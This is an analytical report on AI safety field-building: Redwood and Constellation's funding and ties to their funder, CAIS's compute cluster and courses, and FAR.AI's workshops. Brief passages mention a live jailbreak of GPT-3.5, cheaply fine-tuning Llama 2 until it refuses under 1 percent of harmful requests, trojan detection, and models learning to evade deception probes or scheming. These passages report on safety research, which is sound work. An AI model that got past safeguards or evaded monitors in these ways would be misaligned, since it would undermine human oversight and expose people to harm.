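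The critics counted just over $21 million in grants to Redwood by March 2023. About $20 million came from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The critics attributed roughly two thirds ($14 million) to Redwood's own operations and one third ($7 million) to Constellation. Thomas confirmed in the discussion that around a third of the money was for running the office.

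Open Philanthropy's records support the total. In 2021 it recommended four grants to Redwood worth $9.42 million, and in August 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, for a sum of $20.12 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists only two grants to Redwood, worth $8.79 million, so other donors may have supplied the remaining $630,000 of the 2021 grants.

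These records can't confirm the split, because both rounds were for "general support" and their descriptions don't mention an office. The 2023 grants allow an indirect check. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* records a June 2023 grant of $3 million for the office alone. Redwood's next general grant from Open Philanthropy was $5.3 million. The office grant was 36 percent of the combined total, close to the one-third share that Thomas and the critics had cited. The comparison is rough, since the grants may have covered different lengths of time.

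Combining research and office space in one grant quickly misled people about Redwood's research funding. The critics wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley with about $3 million a year. They seem to have averaged the whole $21 million over two years. Without the office money, Redwood had about $7 million a year, or 2.3 times the center's funding. Another reader judged Redwood's research against $20 million in funding, until Thomas objected and the critics advised people to use $14 million instead.

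### The funder in the building

Open Philanthropy was Redwood's largest donor and also paid Redwood for the space its staff used. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's four-person board. According to the critics, another board member's spouse was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a different grantmaker there. The critics didn't say whether any of these people had worked on Redwood's grants. One reader who found the ties very troubling asked about this, which matters because a grantmaker who takes no part in a decision can do little to bias it.

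A funder has good reasons to stay close. Most grantmakers learn about a project from reports by people who want more money, but a grantmaker who works down the hall can see which projects have stalled and who has left. One of Redwood's defenders pointed out that investors normally take board seats in companies they fund, and that FTX's investors were criticized for not doing so after the exchange collapsed. Closeness did produce useful advice at Redwood, where the funder warned against growing too fast. But Thomas went ahead anyway, so the funder's people could see the problem but were unable, or perhaps unwilling, to prevent it.

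The comparison with investors is also limited because foundations don't get the same feedback. An investor who misjudges a company loses money, and the share price reflects what other buyers think. If a foundation's staff like the people at Redwood and hear about the research mainly from them, the staff can remain too optimistic for years. They would also have found it awkward to judge the office on its merits, since they could have lost their own desks by cutting its grant.

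Redwood left much of its research unpublished, and the critics thought it had little reason to write for outside evaluators when its main funder already knew its plans. Donors who knew no one at the office then had far less information about its work. This can make a funder better informed while leaving fewer outsiders who know enough to tell it when it is wrong.

Closeness can also affect which groups a funder has time to consider. Steinhardt, Redwood's adviser, guessed that Open Philanthropy spent much more staff time on Redwood than on most grants because of the board seat. He was disappointed that it hadn't funded some academics he considered obvious choices, and thought it was biased against academia. Open Philanthropy disagreed that it was biased. One of its grantmakers said Steinhardt had sent a list of academics in late 2022, when applications from groups that had lost FTX money were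 taking up all their time. The grantmaker admitted that they should have contacted at least a few of the academics sooner.

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, doubted that Redwood had taken anything from these academics. He thought the funder had more money than it could easily spend and would not have given the academics much more without Redwood. His argument answers the complaint about money better than the complaint about attention. An academic who never met the grantmakers at lunch had to wait for someone to pass on their name, and in this case nobody acted on the list of names for months after that.

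### Complaints about the culture

The critics also collected complaints about working in the office. More than ten people, five of them Constellation members, said they felt pressure to conform or defer to others, for instance in conversations at lunch. Between five and ten people, two or three of them members, felt that others in and outside the office saw them more as potential romantic partners than as colleagues. Some said they were uncomfortable visiting because of the work culture and the lack of women and people from racial minorities.

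Outsiders cannot verify these complaints because the critics kept their sources confidential. The critics corrected the complaints several times in the first days after publication, and withdrew one about flirting when they learned that the incident had happened somewhere else. One reader objected that the original wording about social pressure was broad enough to fit any workplace. The critics agreed that the charge was hard to judge and made it more specific, saying that people felt they had to behave as they thought the funders and senior leaders wanted.

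By contrast, the member of ARC Evals who had praised MLAB said she felt very comfortable at Constellation as a woman, and had never felt that she had to defer or that people were judging her as a possible date. She added that she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes oblivious to things that bother others, so her experience might not be strong evidence about theirs. She was also close to Redwood socially. Nanda said he liked the office a lot. Regular users would be likely to speak well of the office even if the complaints were true, because people who disliked it had less reason to keep coming.

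Bill, from the team that ran Constellation, replied that the team cared a lot about being welcoming and invited people to email him. When Nanda suggested that an anonymous form would bring in more criticism, Bill said that the office had one, but only for people inside it.

The charge of deference matters most for judging Constellation as a field-building effort. Constellation tells donors on its donation-site page, *Constellation Institute, Inc*, that many researchers have improved their work, or even changed direction, after collaborating there. They may have heard better arguments, or junior people may have adopted the views of neighbours who had more prestige or controlled grants. Constellation gives no examples that would let a donor tell which happened.

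The critics also called Redwood a gatekeeper because it ran both the bootcamp and the office. They gave no example of someone it had unfairly kept out. But when grantmakers work in an office, whoever decides who else can work there also influences who gets to know them, even unintentionally. Researchers who don't get in have alternatives, such as FAR.AI's shared office, but they won't work alongside the same people there.

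### Leaving Redwood

The funder's descriptions of its grants give the best public evidence of when Constellation became independent.

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Constellation's status in the funder's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Redwood, general support | $9.42 million | Not mentioned |
| August 2022 | Redwood, general support for 18 months | $10.7 million | Not mentioned |
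| June 2023 | Constellation, office space for about 20 organizations | $3 million | "a project of Redwood Research" |
| After June 2023 | Constellation, general support | $3.2 million | "an independent research center" |
| June 2024 | Constellation, programmes and operating expenses | $16.75 million | Not stated |

Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support* lists the undated $3.2 million grant as a follow-up to the June 2023 grant, so it probably came before the much larger grants that Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* dates to June 2024. If so, the separation happened sometime in those 12 months. The last three rows total almost $23 million, more than the critics had counted for Redwood and the office together.

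Neither organization seems to have explained the decision publicly, so the reasons given here are guesses. The critique may have contributed, since a separate nonprofit addresses some of the concern about conflicts of interest. Handing over the office would also have left Redwood's leaders with less to manage. It is also odd for one of the 20 organizations an office serves to own it, particularly when some of them compete for the same grants.

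### Constellation on its own

*Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship, in Berkeley* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023) invited applications in October 2023 for two programmes that winter. The Astra Fellowship pairs people who are new to AI safety research with senior advisers, and its first cohort ran from January to April 2024. The other programme, now called the Visiting Fellowship, brings full-time safety researchers to the office for three to six months. Constellation also holds workshops, helps new organizations get started, and supports the fellowship programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI.

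By April 2026 Constellation had grown to 60,000 square feet, twice the space it had under Redwood, with around 30 employees and a budget of about $20 million a year. About 250 people worked there each day.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* advertises that over 80 percent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. This figure is weak evidence of the programme's effect without the size of the cohort or any information about similar applicants who didn't get in. One case provides somewhat better evidence. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Constellation that they first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, through Astra.

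The leadership has been less stable. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Head of Communications*, Constellation offered a post reporting to a chief executive. By April 2026 a president, Meghna Mann, headed the leadership team. In October 2026 Constellation listed Nicole Ross, previously its director of convening, as interim chief executive, which suggests it still had to find a permanent one. Most of its employees run programmes, events or the building, so the new chief executive will have a large say in how much influence researchers have.

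### What Redwood's ownership added

If Redwood's research improved the office, the effect should have been strongest while Redwood owned it. An office has no syllabus, so the content check hardly applies. Redwood's researchers may have had a say in who got a desk, but no public rule or record shows how Redwood chose. Redwood's own staff used the office every day and would have suffered if it had been noisy, badly managed or full of dull company. That gave Redwood a strong reason to run a good office, but less reason to notice whether it was good for outsiders.

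Redwood's change of mind about interpretability seems to have made no difference to Constellation. The office served people with many different research agendas, so it had no reason to shrink when one of them produced disappointing results. Nothing suggests that Redwood gave up ownership of the office because of a research finding. Redwood did worst at keeping separate accounts for the office. The June 2023 grant began to fix that while Redwood still owned the office, which shows that the funder could have separated the money earlier without separating the organizations.

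Constellation lost little that an outsider can see when it left Redwood, because many of the links between the two survived. In a testimonial reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, a former Astra fellow credits a mentor called Buck, evidently Shlegeris, with teaching them to do good research. The fellow then took a job at Redwood and now runs a team there. Redwood can still train people it may want to hire, but no longer has to manage the building where it trains them.

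Researchers also still have some authority over Constellation. In April 2026 its board consisted of Thomas, Bregan, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, and Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI. Evans has also mentored fellows, as a participant recalls in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. He can see how the training works and vote on how the organization responds, although he does his research elsewhere.

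The separation did much less to change Constellation's ties to its funder. Coefficient Giving funds Constellation, and at least six of its staff have been Astra mentors, including Max Nadeau, the former MLAB teaching assistant. These mentors have useful knowledge to pass on, and they see promising people at work before those people apply for grants. But a fellow who disagrees with one of them may be disagreeing with a future funder, and Constellation itself would find Coefficient Giving very hard to replace.

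## The Center for AI Safety's compute cluster and courses

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has treated field-building as one of its main jobs since Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. Hendrycks directs both the organization and its research. According to the CAIS *About us* page, its researchers study deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and try to make the systems more reliable and secure. CAIS counts computing services, fellowships, competitions and courses as field-building. It also does advocacy, which has included advising governments and organizing a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

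CAIS has separate teams for research, for the engineers who run the compute cluster, and for most other field-building. Hendrycks oversees all three, so if CAIS uses its research to correct its field-building, it probably does so mainly through him.

### Where the money goes

In 2022 CAIS had five employees, took in $6.66 million and spent $816,760, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile drawn from its tax filing. It began spending much more when it opened the cluster in February 2023. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a similar profile, lists two programmes for that year, the cluster at $2.8 million and other field-building at $1.2 million. The field-building money paid for a technical course, work on a textbook, a fellowship for philosophers, workshops for legal scholars, student scholarships and a competition.

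The total for field-building in 2023 was $4 million, with 70 percent going to the cluster. Impala lists no amount for research or advocacy, so readers can't tell from these figures whether CAIS spent more on research than on helping other people do research.

The cost of advocacy is even harder to estimate because CAIS does some of it through a separate organization, the CAIS Action Fund, which files its own accounts. Cause IQ lists the fund's 2023 revenue as $718,870. In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that the fund had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and had lobbied Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute $10 million.

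The donors' records don't show the split either. Cause IQ lists two grants from Good Ventures, of $5.16 million and $4.03 million, both for general support. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1.87 million for general support, which its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) describes as an exit grant that would cover about a year of operations. That grant was less than the cluster alone cost in 2023, so CAIS needed reserves or other donors to keep everything going.

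CAIS's review of 2023 listed many achievements but no costs. When CAIS posted it on a forum for effective altruists, a reader asked for the year's total spending to judge the organization's cost-effectiveness. The 2024 review also left out costs, although CAIS had published cost models for some of its programmes in 2023.

### Why academics borrow computers

To study a large language model closely, a researcher has to fit it into her computers' memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 140 gigabytes if each parameter uses two bytes. An A100, the type of chip in the CAIS cluster, has 80 gigabytes, so she needs two of them to load the model. Training takes far more memory, because the usual method stores several other numbers for each parameter, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 chips,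 before counting the memory needed to process any text. The chips must also exchange data constantly, so they need fast connections to one another.

Some universities provide this equipment, but many researchers have to share it. Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale* describes a cluster of 248 H100s, a newer and faster chip, which more than 190 research groups use. Professors new to the cluster start with 5,000 free GPU-hours, enough to run eight chips for 26 days. CAIS has about the same number of chips for about 20 labs, an average of 13 per lab compared with 1.3 per group at Stanford. The actual difference is smaller, since many of Stanford's groups probably use little computing and CAIS's own researchers use some of its capacity.

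A few academics have access to much larger clusters. The Kempner AI Cluster at Harvard has 1,144 GPUs, more than four times as many as CAIS's cluster. A researcher there has little reason to apply to use CAIS's, but one at a university without such a cluster may have no other way to train a large model.

### Who gets in and how they share

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has become more selective about who can use its compute cluster. In an early form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, CAIS invited applications mainly from professors because capacity was limited, and it then had to stop accepting applications for a while. By September 2025, it was admitting new outside users only if they had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt.

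Projects must concern the safety of machine-learning systems. For examples of suitable topics, CAIS refers applicants to its online course and to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and three colleagues. It will consider other topics if the applicant can explain how the work would make machine learning safer.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* explains how the cluster works for teams that have access. The cluster has 32 machines with eight A100 chips each, hosted on Oracle's cloud service. Users submit jobs to a queue. A job's place depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much its group has used the cluster compared with other groups, so nobody has to decide whose research matters more. A group that requests more chips than it needs therefore waits longer next time.

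CAIS keeps copies of popular models on the cluster so that each team doesn't have to download them, and it usually adds others within a day of a request. Users can ask for help in a chat channel. Each user has 500 gigabytes of storage by default and can apply for more.

### Whose research the cluster supports

CAIS lists 53 papers that the cluster has supported, about half the number it had supported by the end of 2024, and names authors for 52 of them. Hendrycks co-wrote eight, or about 15 percent. Andy Zou co-wrote three of those eight and one other paper on the list. These counts may understate CAIS's involvement, because CAIS gives only one name for several papers and doesn't identify its employees. CAIS also chose which papers to list, so they aren't a random sample.

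Most of the papers come from outside the Center. David Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, is an author of five. Owain Evans, who also sits on Constellation's board, is an author of four. One of Evans's papers describes the "reversal curse", in which a language model that learns "A is B" in training often can't work out that B is A. Other groups used the cluster to detect malware on Android phones or find flaws in software. Hendrycks's 2021 paper includes defence against cyberattacks in its agenda for AI safety, though some people would class such work as computer security.

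CAIS also benefits considerably from the cluster. Judging by its authors, one of the listed papers is HarmBench, a set of tests CAIS developed to measure how easily people can get a model to misbehave. CAIS says the American and British AI Safety Institutes used HarmBench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. If the eight papers Hendrycks co-wrote used an average amount of computing, about $430,000 of the cluster's $2.8 million in 2023 would have paid for CAIS's own research. The true figure could be very different, since one paper may need a hundred times as much computing as another.

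The cluster also brings CAIS into contact with people it wants to work with. At least four professors on the list of supported papers, including Dawn Song of Berkeley and Jinwoo Shin of KAIST in South Korea, later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks. Such collaboration is a benefit of combining research with field-building. But some of the people best qualified to criticize CAIS's research also depend on its cluster. There is no sign that this has stopped anyone from criticizing CAIS, but CAIS would have trouble detecting it if it had.

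### Counting users and papers

CAIS has published several sets of figures for the cluster, which mostly agree once they are in order of date.

| Date of the figures | Users | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Undated *About us* page | 100 | 170 across all of CAIS's programmes |
| November 2023 | Around 200, on 63 projects | 32 |
| End of 2023, from the tax filing | Over 200, on 63 projects | 36 published or under review |
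| December 2024 | Around 350 since the cluster opened | 109 in total, 77 of them new |

The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported 32 papers in November and another 77 in 2024, for a total of 109. CAIS seems to have added the 2024 papers to the November figure, which would explain why starting from the 36 papers in the tax filing gives a different total. The 170 papers on the *About us* page are counted differently and may include many of the more than 140 papers that a 2022 workshop drew.

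The figure of 350 researchers includes everyone the cluster has ever supported, so it can only rise, and it doesn't show donors how many people use the cluster now. By the end of 2024, the 109 papers had more than 4,000 citations, an average of about 37 each, but a few famous papers usually account for much of such a total. The citation count will also keep rising even if the cluster supports no new work.

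### What would have happened without it

In 2023 CAIS asked its users how much the cluster had helped. Seventy percent of the labs that replied said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it had made them significantly faster. CAIS did not report how many labs replied. If all 20 or so did, 70 percent would be about 14 labs. In the tax filing, CAIS gave the figure as 70 percent of *researchers*, which sounds like many more people.

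These answers are believable, but they may overstate the cluster's effect. People who want to keep using free computers have a reason to praise them. A project that would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster might also have reached the same conclusion with a smaller model or fewer experiments.

Supported projects varied in how much they needed CAIS's cluster. One paper showed that someone with a few hundred dollars could retrain Meta's Llama 2 model to refuse fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. The research probably cost more than that because of trial and error, but much of it could have been paid for without CAIS. A study that trained a large model many times would have been much harder to fund elsewhere.

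The best comparison would be between the teams CAIS accepted and similar teams it rejected for lack of space. CAIS could check what the rejected teams published over the next two years and whether they found computing power elsewhere. Researchers who wanted access after CAIS stopped taking applications could also serve as a comparison group, but only if CAIS kept their names.

The cost per paper is easy to misread without that comparison. Dividing $2.8 million by the 36 papers from 2023 gives about $78,000 per paper. If the cluster was essential to only a quarter of them, each additional paper cost about $311,000. The cost per paper could also be lower than $78,000, because some of the computing in 2023 went into papers that came out in 2024.

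### How much research guides the cluster

In 2025 CAIS still referred cluster applicants to a 2021 paper for a list of suitable topics, although it had since begun working on international strategy and had argued that many safety tests mostly measure general ability. The list doesn't seem to have restricted researchers much, given the range of papers the cluster has supported. That is good for researchers with other ideas, but it also means that CAIS's later findings have had little visible effect on the cluster's purpose.

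When CAIS admitted only people with grants from Schmidt Sciences, it in effect let the philanthropy make the first selection of users. The reviewers there may be excellent researchers, but a computing company with no interest in safety could adopt the same rule. CAIS's expertise mattered more when it judged proposals from anyone.

The cluster's main strength is how well it serves its users. CAIS's own researchers run experiments on the same machines as everyone else, so they also lose time if the network fails or the software is out of date. They know what safety researchers need, which may be why CAIS offers a help desk and a shared library of models. Running a research group alongside the cluster helps CAIS provide good service more than it helps CAIS choose whom to serve.

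CAIS has not publicly explained why it restricted new access to the cluster. CAIS might have run short of money after losing its largest funder, or existing users might have taken up all the cluster's capacity. Neither reason would be a research judgement. The restriction would be a much better example of research correcting field-building if CAIS had concluded that academics no longer needed the cluster, or that the extra papers weren't worth the cost.

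By publishing the cluster's cost, CAIS disclosed more than Redwood ever did for its bootcamps. CAIS could also easily report how much computing went to its own researchers and how much to everyone else, because its software already has to track each group's usage to run the queue.

### ML Safety Scholars

In the summer of 2022, before it had a compute cluster, CAIS ran Machine Learning Safety Scholars (MLSS), a full-time online programme mostly for undergraduates. More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, later wrote a detailed report on it for people who might run something similar.

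The students spent two weeks on basic machine learning, three on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and three on safety. An optional final project extended the programme from the planned nine weeks to ten. Students wrote code, summarized research papers and read longer arguments about why AI might be dangerous. Teaching assistants offered 16 hours of help a week, spread across time zones.

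All the courses were already free online or soon would be, so MLSS had to offer something people couldn't get by studying alone. It gave them deadlines, help, company and a $4,500 stipend. Most graduates told CAIS they wouldn't have taken part without the stipend.

Of the 104 students, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Thirteen of those who left gave personal, family or health reasons, and 12 wanted to spend the time on something else. Applicants had confirmed that they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many had assumed that figure was exaggerated. Woodside thought a blunter warning would have prevented many of the dropouts.

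Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which surprised him because he had assumed people involved in effective altruism wouldn't cheat. At least two seemed to have enrolled only to get the stipend by copying, and CAIS expelled them. More often, the students who cheated were struggling. Woodside partly blamed his own rules. He had set deadlines a week after the material they covered, so students put off starting it, and he had been reluctant to grant extensions, so those who fell behind had few honest ways to catch up.

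Woodside estimated that women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times those of men, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. A rough conversion to the more common 95 percent interval gives about 1.7 to 18, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Women more often left for personal reasons, and CAIS detected plagiarism among them more often. Woodside wrote that he should have contacted students who were falling behind, especially women, and offered them more time.

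Students also found the deep learning section too fast and the machine learning section less useful. Because they needed extra time for deep learning, they spent about two weeks on safety instead of three. The discussion groups often had no leader, and some students ended up talking to people who had turned off their cameras and microphones.

Woodside gives no total cost. Each of the 63 graduates received a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project, so stipends alone came to between $252,000 and $283,500. Woodside also worked at least 30 hours a week on the programme while it ran. An FTX Future Fund regranting programme provided financial support, and another fund paid Woodside's salary for the first half of his work, so CAIS's accounts may not show the full cost.

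Graduates liked the programme, and 44 of the 63 said it had made them think AI safety was more important, while only one said less important. CAIS got a 100 percent response rate by requiring graduates to complete the anonymous survey before they received their final stipend payment, but it surveyed only people who had finished. Woodside acknowledged this bias. He thought what the students went on to do would be the real test, and planned to ask them the following spring. Half the graduates were in their first or second year of university, so even the following spring would have been early to judge.

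### From summer school to Coursera

CAIS seems not to have repeated MLSS in its original form. In 2023 it ran two online cohorts of Introduction to ML Safety, the course that had supplied the last part of MLSS. Students got discussion groups, mentoring and "a small stipend", according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page. CAIS reported about 100 participants in its annual review, but in its tax filing for the same year it reported that 291 people trained through the course. CAIS doesn't explain the difference, though it may have included people in the filing who followed the course in some other way.

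CAIS's next online course was for a different audience. It was based on *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook CAIS published in December 2024 that draws on safety engineering, economics and philosophy and requires no background in machine learning. The course had 240 participants that year. CAIS later advertised it as "training 1000+ future AI safety leaders", a generous description of people who signed up for an introductory course. CAIS gives no evidence of how many became leaders in AI safety.

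CAIS now also offers an online introduction to AI safety with Coursera, covering what drives AI development, the main risks and how to govern them. In about four years CAIS has gone from paying 104 selected students to study full-time to letting almost anyone study at home. The newer courses are closer to outreach than to training, because they can reach many more people at little extra cost but offer less help and fewer chances to notice promising researchers.

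### Expertise or a house view

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and his colleagues, divides the field into four areas. CAIS used similar headings for its technical course and later for a prize. The table matches each area with work that CAIS has done or supported.

| Area | What it covers | Related work at CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Models that withstand attacks and unusual situations | HarmBench; "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model as it starts to produce something dangerous |
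| Monitoring | Finding hidden or dangerous behaviour | Competitions to detect trojans, hidden triggers that change what a model does |
| Alignment | Getting models to pursue acceptable goals | A test of whether models deceive or seek power in text-based games |
| Systemic safety | Reducing wider dangers, partly by using AI for defence | Computing time for research on malware and software flaws |

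This overlap could simply reflect what Hendrycks knows from his own research. Students are better off learning from someone who has run the experiments, and any introductory course has to divide up the field somehow. But a student who knows only this course may not realize that other researchers would divide it differently. Redwood, for instance, came to organize much of its work around AI control.

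The more serious concern is whether students hear the best objections to the main argument, that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In the MLSS report, Woodside, who managed the course, admitted that he should have included more counterarguments and said he would add a set by the researcher Katja Grace. Forty-four students came to see AI safety as more important after taking the course, but the survey can't separate what they learned from what the selection of readings persuaded them of. The students were also a sympathetic audience, since 90 percent of graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two thirds had read a book on the subject.

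The textbook relies less on CAIS's own research because it borrows so much from established disciplines. It therefore promotes Hendrycks's experiments less, but this also weakens the case that CAIS needed a research group to write it. Someone outside CAIS who knew safety engineering and economics well could have written large parts of it.

CAIS's link to advocacy could also bias its courses. It teaches students how governments might regulate AI while a sister organization campaigns for particular laws. Universities have the same problem when a professor who advises a political party teaches politics, and they rely on colleagues, examiners and rival courses to keep the teaching fair. CAIS's students could read critics too, but CAIS decides whether to assign them. It could reduce the concern with little effort by asking a well-informed sceptic to write a chapter or teach a session.

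### A prize and an exam

Schmidt Sciences supported SafeBench, the competition for new safety tests, and 120 researchers had registered by the end of 2024. The competition gave CAIS new tests it didn't have to build itself and gave entrants a reason to work on safety.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by CAIS researchers, found that scores on most tests of language models, including many safety tests, rise with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. A company could therefore appear to make its models safer just by making them more capable. This finding was useful to SafeBench entrants. If the judges marked down entries with this flaw, SafeBench would be a good example of research improving field-building, because a prize committee without its own researchers might have rewarded those entries.

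Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of very difficult questions, is harder to classify, though CAIS's 2024 review lists it under research. Researchers use the questions to track how quickly AI is improving. More than 1,200 people had contributed by December 2024, many of whom may never have worked with AI safety researchers. The *New York Times* covered its release in January 2025, which also brought publicity. But it measures ability rather than safety, and people don't become safety researchers by contributing a question about chemistry or classics. CAIS argues that people can't oversee AI systems properly unless they know what the systems can do.

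### How much research guides the courses

Hendrycks helped design the MLSS materials and made at least one clear improvement while the programme was running. He suggested that students read research papers and write down a strength and a weakness of each. Students overwhelmingly liked this, and many said it made them less afraid of papers. The exercise came from the habits of research rather than any particular finding. An experienced researcher is likely to think of it because he does the same thing himself.

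There is less evidence that findings have changed the courses. Since 2022, CAIS's teaching and research have both moved from technical problems towards society and governance. In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*, about competition between states, with Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. But CAIS had finished its textbook on the social side of AI before then. The courses may have followed Hendrycks's interests, or he may have become more interested in policy partly through writing the book.

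CAIS kept the details of how it selected MLSS students private so that later applicants couldn't game the process. Woodside found that none of the selection factors was significantly related to graduates' grades or predicted who would drop out. This may be only because CAIS had already rejected the weakest applicants, leaving small differences among those it admitted. Selection matters less for the newer courses, which have places for many more people.

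CAIS reports how many people it has taught, but not how many it has hired or how many have used its cluster. A bad course therefore does it little harm. Redwood hired six people from its first bootcamp within months and would have noticed if they couldn't do the work. CAIS could not have found out nearly as quickly, because it was teaching beginners, many of them years away from their first research job.

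CAIS's accounts are also less informative about the courses than about the cluster. The $1.2 million for field-building in 2023 covered fellowships, workshops and competitions as well as the courses, and no public information shows the cost per student. The textbook makes that cost harder to estimate, since people will be reading it for years after CAIS paid for the writing.

CAIS's stated rule is to try projects on a small scale, compare the results with its predictions, and then expand them or end them. MLSS might be an example. Woodside recommended dropping the section on basic machine learning and spending more time on deep learning. The 2023 cohorts centred on the safety course, but they don't appear to have spent more time on deep learning. The change may have had more to do with money, since CAIS would have struggled to find another $250,000 or more for stipends after FTX collapsed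 in November 2022.

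## FAR.AI's workshops and office

FAR.AI has done little teaching compared with Redwood and CAIS. Most of its field-building brings together people who already have careers, at workshops, at policy conferences and in its shared office, FAR.Labs. Attendees risk less time at these events than at a bootcamp, since a bad workshop wastes only two days. But two days of talks also produce less evidence of what they achieved than a course does.

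### From incubator to "adoption"

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in July 2022. It first operated as a project of another charity and incorporated that October, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI reported in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) that by the end of 2023 it had 12 staff, had produced 13 papers, ran an office with 40 members and had reached more than 160 machine-learning researchers through its events. Five of the staff did technical research. Three others supported the researchers, ran the office and organized the events, so research and field-building shared staff as well as funding.

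FAR.AI then described itself as an incubator and accelerator for safety research. It said other safety labs committed to a single research direction, whereas it would try several and expand the most promising. One of its questions was whether AI systems that outperform people still have weaknesses an opponent could exploit, so its researchers looked for them in programs that play the board game Go better than any human. They found ways to attack one of them, KataGo, and Gleave and Tony Wang presented the results at a leading machine-learning conference in 2023. Go suits this kind of research because the score shows whether an attack has worked, which is often harder to tell with a chatbot.

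By 2026 FAR.AI called itself an AI security "research and adoption" non-profit and had a more ambitious plan. Its researchers develop ideas, and it uses events and grants to interest other researchers in them. It then picks the best ideas from the wider field and tests them on models nearly as large as the leading ones. Finally, it tries to get companies and governments to use the results by testing models before release, advising developers and bringing decision-makers together.

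For the research on Go, a hypothetical example might be holding a workshop on defences against such attacks, building the best defence into a large language model and persuading a company to adopt it. FAR.AI does not seem to have published an account of taking any one idea through every stage. Still, the plan gives field-building a specific role between research and its use, which Redwood's bootcamps and CAIS's courses never had.

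In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced the funding commitments it had received during 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually.

### Inside an Alignment Workshop

FAR.AI's main events are the Alignment Workshops, which it usually holds just before or after a big machine-learning conference. FAR.AI may have taken over the series from others. According to its list of *Past Events*, researchers from AI companies and universities organized the first workshop, for 80 people in San Francisco in February 2023. FAR.AI reports a total of about 150 participants at two workshops that year, which is too small to include the February workshop.

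The second workshop took place in New Orleans in December 2023, before the NeurIPS conference, because of which many of the people FAR.AI wanted were already coming to the city. It drew 149 participants from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government agencies, FAR.AI reported in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave the keynote. There were 12 other presentations and 25 lightning talks, and more than 500 people came to an evening party.

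Some of the talks introduced the subject, and others reported new research. Gleave explained the risks of advanced AI and the main kinds of safety research. In a live demonstration, Zico Kolter got GPT-3.5 to offer help with hotwiring a car, which showed how easily someone could get around the model's safeguards. Sam Bowman described experiments in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge find the right answer. The judges became more accurate, though the debates had to stay short and fairly simple.

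By the London workshop in March 2026, more of the programme was about government. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes talks by 34 people to an audience of more than 200. Eight speakers worked at Google DeepMind, two at the European Union's AI Office and only two at FAR.AI, although others may have presented work done with FAR.AI.

The programme included differing views. Gleave argued in his opening talk that the field already had useful tools, such as probes that detect deception from a model's internal signals, but was mostly failing to use them. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind warned that training a model against such detectors may teach it to evade them. Two other speakers discussed AI debate. One had found that it made models less likely to manipulate the AI system judging them, and the other that debaters could exploit a judge's biases. Christopher Summerfield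 of Oxford compared research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. He thought circular methods might be misleading the researchers.

FAR.AI asks workshop applicants about their background, what they hope to learn and whom they would like to meet. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a researcher who had recently moved into the field from physics and industry wrote that the selection was stricter than she expected. FAR.AI invited about 15 percent of the applicants from her fellowship in Cambridge, and she knew of about four who got in.

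The talks gave her a quick survey of the field, but she found the conversations more valuable. Participants arranged meetings through an app, and she had three or four a day as well as many unplanned ones. She was studying how to tell whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or has only stopped showing it. She asked many people why researchers usually look for the answer in a model's activations, which change with every input, rather than in its weights, which stay the same. Some asked what exactly she was trying to measure, and she found that question more useful than an answer.

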